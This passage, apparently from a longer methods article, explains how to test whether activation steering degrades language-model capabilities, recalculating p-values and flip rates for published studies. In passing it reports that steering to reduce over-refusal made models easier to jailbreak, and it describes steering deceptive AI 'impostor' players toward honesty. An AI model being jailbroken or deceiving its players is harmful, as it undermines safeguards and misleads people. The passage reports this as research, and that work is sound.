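In further tests on 512 problems, steering at several points in each solution changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that none of their vectors reliably improved reasoning. The counts in the table are too small to show whether steering helped some kinds of problem and hurt others, or whether the changes were noise. Rerunning the problems whose outcomes changed several times with and without steering, and counting only the new runs, would help distinguish real effects from noise.

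*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals on 13 datasets. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Responses the original model was uncertain about switched far more often than those it was confident about.

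The 21% comes from a dataset of multi-turn conversations, which an automatic judge scored. On some of the other datasets, only 40% to 55% of the changes this judge reported were real, so the 21% may be too high. The rates of 13% to 14% on two multiple-choice datasets don't depend on the judge.

Hua and colleagues also found that the changes could favour one social group over another. Biased responses about short people fell by 14.1% in one quantized model, and those about men rose by 18.6% in another. These two figures come from models of very different sizes, although the paper describes the range as occurring within one model. Across the quantized versions of a single model, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The larger figures are also the extremes of many comparisons, so they probably overstate the true changes.

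The idea of treating flips as a warning sign comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that compressed models often behaved differently from the originals despite similar accuracy, and proposed the flip rate as a measure of quality. Kübler and colleagues object that flips have no principled null hypothesis, since even changing the hardware causes some.

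Both sides have a point, and measuring the noise helps reconcile them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes to see how many answers flip without compression. The same check works for steering. Under Bellibatlu and colleagues' formula, the flip rate exceeds the average flip rate between identical runs by the average of (p₁ − p₀)², where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success on a question without and with steering. Because squares are never negative, gains on some questions can't cancel losses on others. If 8% of answers in Example A flipped between identical runs, the excess would be 0.024. Its square root is 0.155, so steering would typically have moved the chance of success on a question by about 15 points, up or down.

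That estimate is rough, because the flip rate alone has a standard error of 1.4 points. A large excess would show that steering changed what the model can do on particular questions. Whether that is harmful depends on which questions the model now answers worse and who needs those answers.

### When related behaviour gets worse

Steering can also cause harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, and they still mostly refused plainly harmful requests. But they became easier to jailbreak with prompts written to get round their safeguards. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety score on such prompts fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method. Steering models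 to rely more on information in the prompt also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant information.

The evidence that steering preserved general abilities is weaker than it seems. In three cases, MMLU accuracy fell by 7 or 8 percentage points, and Goyal and Daumé count these drops as not significant. With 500 questions, drops that large would normally be significant even in an unpaired test.

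It is also hard to guess which related behaviours need checking. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that the similarity between two steering vectors explains at most 23% of how much steering one behaviour affects the other. Comparing vectors therefore cannot replace testing the behaviours that would matter most if they got worse.

### Damage that the scoring misses

Multiple-choice tests often score a single answer token, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in real use has to keep working through a whole response. Raj chose settings meant to lower scores by at most 3 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, then had the models write 288 sets of three responses to open-ended prompts. In 12 sets, at least one response had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B and made up a sixth of that model's sets.

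Multiple-choice tests can be more sensitive to steering than tests of long text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering changed MMLU scores more than scores on two benchmarks of written responses. One method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points.

A benchmark can also be too hard or too easy to show damage. If the unsteered model gets only 25 of 500 questions right, steering can't lower its accuracy by more than 5 points. Goyal and Daumé's smallest model scored zero on GSM8K, mostly because it didn't follow the required answer format, so every steering method appeared to cause no loss. If the questions are very easy, a model may still answer them correctly after losing some ability.

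Format problems can also appear under steering. In *Angular Steering* (2025), a model often solved school mathematics problems correctly but lost marks for formatting, and its measured accuracy fluctuated with the steering setting. When *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) applied earlier methods to every token, the models responded to MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses, from which no answer could be recovered.

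Dropping unreadable answers is the worst way to handle them. Suppose 30 of the steered model's 112 wrong answers in Example A were unreadable, and the unsteered model had answered 20 of those 30 questions correctly.

| Unreadable answers | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 500 | 32 | 20 | −2.4 points | 0.063 |
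| Dropped with their pairs | 470 | 12 | 20 | +1.7 points | 0.945 |

Dropping the pairs removes 20 losses and no gains, which makes a decline look like an improvement. More data would make the mistake more convincing. With ten times as many questions in the same proportions, the apparent improvement would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.00001. Dropping pairs can also hide harm in judge scores. In the variant of Example B (invented) where six responses collapsed, dropping those six would leave a mean delta of exactly zero.

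Raj dropped all 12 sets with an unfinished response before judging. The paper reports this number, but the judge scores cover only the prompts for which every response finished.

It is better to count unreadable answers as wrong by default, as Sprejer and colleagues did. Someone can then read the 30 outputs to check whether the steered model lost knowledge or only failed to format its answers as expected. If all 30 contained the right answer in an unexpected format, the steered model's accuracy would be 83.6% rather than 77.6%.

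On multiple-choice datasets, Hua and colleagues take the model's answer to be the listed option with the highest average token probability, so no answers are missing in either condition. But this method returns an option even when the model would have produced nonsense if it had written freely.

### When the judge is wrong

Random errors by a judge make real harm harder to detect, but systematic errors can hide real harm or make harmless changes look harmful. Suppose steering makes half of the responses in Example B shorter without making them worse, and the judge takes 0.3 points off each of those for brevity. The mean delta would be −0.15, the same as the observed drop. Adding prompts would lower the p-value without correcting the judge's error. If the judge instead overlooked half of the factual errors that steering caused, the measured harm from them would be about half its true size.

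If a judge is equally harsh on steered and unsteered responses, its bias largely cancels in a paired comparison. To find bias that doesn't cancel, people need to check samples of both, without knowing which is which, and compare the judge's errors between the two.

Luo and colleagues required their judge to score at least 0.80 for agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.562. They based their main conclusions about written responses on three human raters and treated the judge's wider results as descriptive.

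### Is it this vector or any disturbance?

Once a drop seems real, researchers often repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If those do as much harm, adding a vector of that length at that layer probably harms the model whatever the vector's direction, and a better vector may not help. If they do little harm, the harm depends on the direction. The comparison helps explain the harm, but the harm still matters because the steered model performs just as badly for its users either way.

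A few random vectors are not enough for a strong conclusion. If the steering vector does more harm than all m random vectors, the one-sided p-value is 1/(m + 1). Liu compared against ten random directions, so the p-value from this test could not have been below 0.09. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random vectors. Raj used 20 for each setting, but used them to check the effect on the target behaviour rather than on capabilities.

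Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each vector's strength until all of them changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They then measured how 960 control vectors affected the target behaviour.

Random directions were an easy comparison to beat. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, and here their cosines with it were typically within 0.014 of zero. Random directions produced 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average, while control vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73%. Beating random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the effect is specific to one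 vector or concept.

Luo and colleagues also built controls from the same pairs of prompts as the steering vector, randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as positive. This swapping doesn't always remove the concept, since a quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector. Four of the 320 controls had a larger effect than the original, and all four were close to copies of it, with cosines above 0.8.

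These measurements cover the intended effect of steering, not harm, for one behaviour at one layer of one model. But the same geometry applies to a test for harm. If a shuffled control lowers accuracy as much as the steering vector does, the two vectors may be nearly the same, so the researcher should check the cosine between them before attributing the drop to a general disturbance.

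## What do published steering results show when tested this way?

A reader who has only two accuracies and the number of questions can still estimate a p-value by assuming a flip rate. The assumed rate can change whether a small drop looks like damage or noise, but it hardly matters for large drops.

### Drops too large to be noise

Sprejer and colleagues tested two Llama models on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They steered the models towards 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, and compared Auto Steer with a prompt that asked for the same behaviour.

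| Model | Neither | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Scores drop by 17.8 and 12.1 points under Auto Steer compared with the models given neither steering nor prompting. The abstract reports larger falls, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, because it uses prompting as the baseline. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering substantially degrades performance and that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. They report p-values below 0.001 but don't name the test.

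The same 171 questions appear under all 14 behaviours, so the answers may not be independent. A pessimistic recalculation treats the 14 answers to a question as no more informative than one. It also assumes that steered and unsteered answers agree only as often as those of two unrelated models with the same accuracies, which gives flip rates of 51% and 33%. The two-sided p-values are still about 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.006 for the larger one.

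These averages hide large differences between behaviours. On the 8B model, steering towards "educational" cut accuracy to 24.7% and "humorous" cut it to 32.2%, while "concise" and "diplomatic" left it at 60.8%, about 3 points below the overall baseline. With 171 questions and an assumed flip rate of 20%, a 3-point drop has a p-value of about 0.4, and the minimum detectable drop is 9.6 points. The study therefore provides strong evidence that steering towards some behaviours reduces accuracy, but almost no evidence about the behaviours with the smallest drops. It also tested only the vendor's recommended strength, so it can't show whether gentler steering would do less damage.

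*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests steering as a defence. The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or cold, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion in three ways. One method adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two change an activation only if it lies on the wrong side of a boundary. The "target" method moves it to a fixed point on the right side, and the "mirror" method reflects it across the boundary. Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

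| Method | MMLU change, honesty | MMLU change, compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | about −13 points | about −7 points |
| Target | −16.4 points | −3.9 points |
| Mirror | −3.3 points | −0.1 points |

The paper concludes that the mirror method preserves capabilities best. It attributes the 16-point fall to the position of the honesty boundary in this model. Tokens from ordinary questions are on the dishonest side, so the target method changes activations that needed no correction. Qwen3.6-27B lost only about 0.6 points with the same method.

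The paper doesn't report how many MMLU questions it used, but the largest fall, 16.4 points, would be significant with about 45 questions even if 30% of answers flipped. The mirror method's 3.3-point loss would need about 350 questions to be significant if 10% of answers flipped, or 700 if 20% did. MMLU's full test set has 14,042 questions, so this loss is probably real too if the paper used even a tenth of them.

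The large drop also makes another of the paper's results harder to interpret. In a game based on *Among Us*, AI players called impostors win by deceiving the others. When the researchers steered the impostors towards honesty with the target method, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. The paper attributes this to honesty rather than worse play, because the two boundary methods work "without measurable capability loss". But the target method caused the 16-point fall with the same honesty vector on the same model. The mirror method raised the win rate to 80% with a much smaller MMLU loss, so it is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

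### Small drops described as preserved capability

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports much smaller losses. The researchers steered 11 models both ways along directions associated with moral concerns such as care and loyalty, using vectors 10% to 40% as long as a typical activation. They measured each model's MMLU accuracy on the same 2,000 questions, counting the most probable of the four answer letters as its answer.

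The main experiments used vectors of up to 20%. In that range, the largest loss was 2.25 points, and nine of the 11 models lost less than 1 point. The paper concludes that this range is safely "capability-preserving" for all 11.

On 2,000 questions, a loss of 2.25 percentage points is a net loss of 45 correct answers. The p-values below are recalculated with the exact McNemar test under two assumed flip rates.

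| Model and vector length | Net answers lost | Drop | Two-sided p, 10% flips | Two-sided p, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, +20% | 45 | 2.25 points | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, −20% | 43 | 2.15 points | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, −20% | 12 | 0.60 points | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first two drops are significant at either flip rate, but they are the worst of 44 comparisons (11 models at four settings). A Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest p-value from 0.002 to about 0.08.

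The results at other strengths make chance a less likely explanation for the losses at 20%, which look like the early part of a real decline. As the vector grew from 10% to 40%, Mistral's loss rose from 1.30 to 2.25, 3.50 and 4.35 points in one direction, and from 0.30 to 1.85, 3.00 and 4.65 in the other. Qwen's loss in the negative direction rose from 0.95 to 5.20 points. The 5.20-point loss would have a p-value below 0.001 even if 40% of the answers flipped. The researchers chose the 20% limit because accuracy held up below it, so the same MMLU results can't serve as an independent check that the limit is safe.

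The missing counts of lost and gained answers would replace the assumed flip rates. If Mistral's net loss of 45 answers came from 45 losses and no gains, the p-value would be practically zero, but if more than about a quarter of the answers flipped, the drop would not be significant. The counts would also give an exact upper bound on the loss. With a 10% flip rate, that bound is about 3.4 points for Mistral, which is within a 4-point margin but not a 3-point one.

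The claim of preserved capability is well supported for most of the other models. Seven of the 11 would pass a non-inferiority test even at their worst setting in the main range, given a 10% flip rate and the 2-point margin that Singh used for compressed models.

Qwen3-30B Instruct would also pass, but only because its score without steering, 26.45%, was so close to the 25% expected from guessing that it could hardly fall. The base version scored 76.25%, so the low score probably reflects a mismatch between the model and the scoring method, not a lack of knowledge. A change of less than a point from that baseline is weak evidence that steering preserved the model's abilities.

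The paper also tests steering with vectors built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. With these vectors, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 3.40 points when steered in one direction and 3.45 in the other. The paper calls these losses "notably larger", but elsewhere describes the range as capability-preserving. If the 3.45-point loss came from a single run on the 2,000 questions, the p-value would be about 0.0007 even at a 20% flip rate. However, one answer is worth 0.05 points, and some of the other changes for this method, such as −0.14 points, are not multiples of that. The published figures may therefore be averages over several vectors, in which case some vectors could have done more harm than the average.

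The unsteered baselines also differ between the two sets of results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 62.90% in the first set and 65.20% in the second, and the base version scored 60.25% and 63.45%. An unsteered score shouldn't depend on which steering method is tested afterward, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The gaps of 2.3 and 3.2 points are larger than any loss from the first method in the main range, so each steered score is comparable only with the baseline from its own set.

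### "Limited changes" and "little-to-no degradation"

Some papers, including *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), summarise their capability results in words. *MetaSteer* trains a small addition to a model's attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, rather than steering with an added vector. The paired tests work the same way. The paper reports "generally limited changes" between the original and adapted models on MMLU and TruthfulQA, with no consistent degradation across models.

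A limited change can still be statistically significant. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the minimum detectable drop is about 0.75 points at an assumed flip rate of 10%, and 1.1 points at 20%. A lack of *consistent* degradation also doesn't rule out harm to a particular model, since one model may lose accuracy while another gains.

Anthropic made a similar claim in 2025 in its work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Its researchers steered models during training to stop them from acquiring bad traits from the data, and reported "little-to-no degradation" in capabilities as measured by MMLU.

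A reader objected that one of the published curves did not show "little-to-no degradation". At a steering strength of 1.0, the model's score for expressing evil fell from about 90% to 50%, but MMLU accuracy also fell from about 58% to 50%. These scores are approximate readings from a graph, but even with an error of a point or two, the drop in accuracy would be too large for that description. If 20% of answers flipped between right and wrong, a drop of 8 points would be significant with only about 130 questions. The description may be fair for other traits or weaker steering.

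Because the steering took place during training, this also compares separately trained models. A paired test on the questions would show whether those particular models differ, but we would need several training runs in each condition to show that steering caused the difference, since two runs can differ by chance.

### A significant loss marked "No"

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used steering to make models better at understanding images. They built vectors from text-only models and added them to related models that also accept images. In one of their tests, What'sUp-A, the model has to say where one household object is in relation to another. They set aside 50 images and tested on the remaining 358.

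One row in Gan and colleagues' results shows a 3.4-point drop, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to −1.4 and a McNemar p-value of 0.00418, yet it is marked "No" in the column headed "Significant?". They were looking for improvements, and they state in the text that they count a result as significant only if the lower end of the interval is above zero. A loss can't qualify under that rule, however strong the evidence. The row also describes a prompting baseline rather than steering, in which an added instruction made the smallest model worse.

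The table gives enough information to recover the missing counts. A drop of 3.4 points on 358 questions is a net loss of 12 answers. With that net loss, an exact McNemar p-value of 0.00418 is possible only with 14 losses and 2 gains. The same method works for other rows, including steering results. (With more than about 25 flips, the published p-values match the plain chi-square version instead.)

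| Intervention and model | Lost | Gained | Flip rate | Change | Published p-value | "Significant?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 2 | 4.5% | −3.4 points | 0.004 | No |
| Probe steering, PaliGemma2-10B | 1 | 12 | 3.6% | +3.1 points | 0.003 | Yes |
| Autoencoder steering, Idefics3-8B | 5 | 12 | 4.7% | +2.0 points | 0.143 | No |
| Mean-shift steering, Idefics3-8B | 35 | 34 | 19.3% | −0.3 points | 0.904 | No |

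The first two rows have almost equally strong evidence, but only the improvement counts as significant. Someone checking for harm would have to ignore the significance column and look at the intervals.

In the last row, steering changed whether the model was right on 69 of 358 questions but changed the total number of correct answers by only one. The interval runs from a loss of 4.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.2, so "No" doesn't mean that the vector was harmless. The same model had a flip rate of 4.7% with a different kind of vector. These recovered rates suggest that 10% and 20% are reasonable flip rates to assume for steering, but the true rate can lie well outside that range. The recovered rates come from a task that the steering was meant to improve, and rates on unrelated tasks may be lower.

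### Twenty-three methods compared

The broadest of these studies is SteerScope, an evaluation suite by Yang and colleagues. They used 15 metrics to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The metrics cover the intended effect, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and how well the effects carry over to other languages. To measure side effects, they compared steered and unsteered scores on the same prompts.

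Side effects and the intended effect both generally grew with steering strength. On both models, any activation steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a prompt written by a language model also had larger combined side effects. On the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised expression of the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale of 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. Steering usually kept its intended effect on prompts in other languages, but its side effects tended to be worse, especially for fluency and relevance. A capability test in English could therefore understate the harm to people who use the model in another language.

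A method fails the comparison with prompting if its combined side effects are even slightly larger than prompting's. This doesn't affect the result for a method that is far worse than prompting, but for one that is nearly as good, the small excess could be noise. Checking this would require a confidence interval on the difference between the two methods.

That interval has to reflect how much results vary between concepts. Yang and colleagues measured MMLU, social bias and truthfulness for 500 concepts, but used only 50 for the more resource-intensive tests, including mathematics and resistance to jailbreaks. If results vary equally between concepts on all the tests, the intervals for the 50-concept tests would be about 3.2 times as wide. The study's evidence is therefore likely to be more precise on knowledge than on mathematics or jailbreaks.

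### What steering papers should report

Most of the uncertainty in these recalculations comes from a few missing numbers. For right-or-wrong answers, a paper should report:

- how many different questions it used, and how many times the model answered each one
- how many answers steering lost and gained at each strength, with unreadable answers counted as wrong and their number given separately
- the unsteered score from the same set of runs
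- how the researchers chose the strength and layer, and how many other settings they tried
- the upper confidence bound on the drop, and the margin if they fixed one in advance

For judge scores, the mean delta, its standard deviation and the number of prompts replace the lost and gained counts. The number of collapsed responses also belongs in the report.

The result in Example A (invented) can be reported in two sentences: "Of 500 answers, steering changed 32 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points (95% interval: a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 5.2; exact two-sided McNemar p = 0.126). The one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop was 4.8 points, below the 5-point margin set before the test."

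Larger studies can put the counts in a table. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 11 models with eight steered settings each, so its table would need 176 numbers, two for each comparison. Releasing the individual answers as well would let other researchers check whether the losses fall mainly in one subject.
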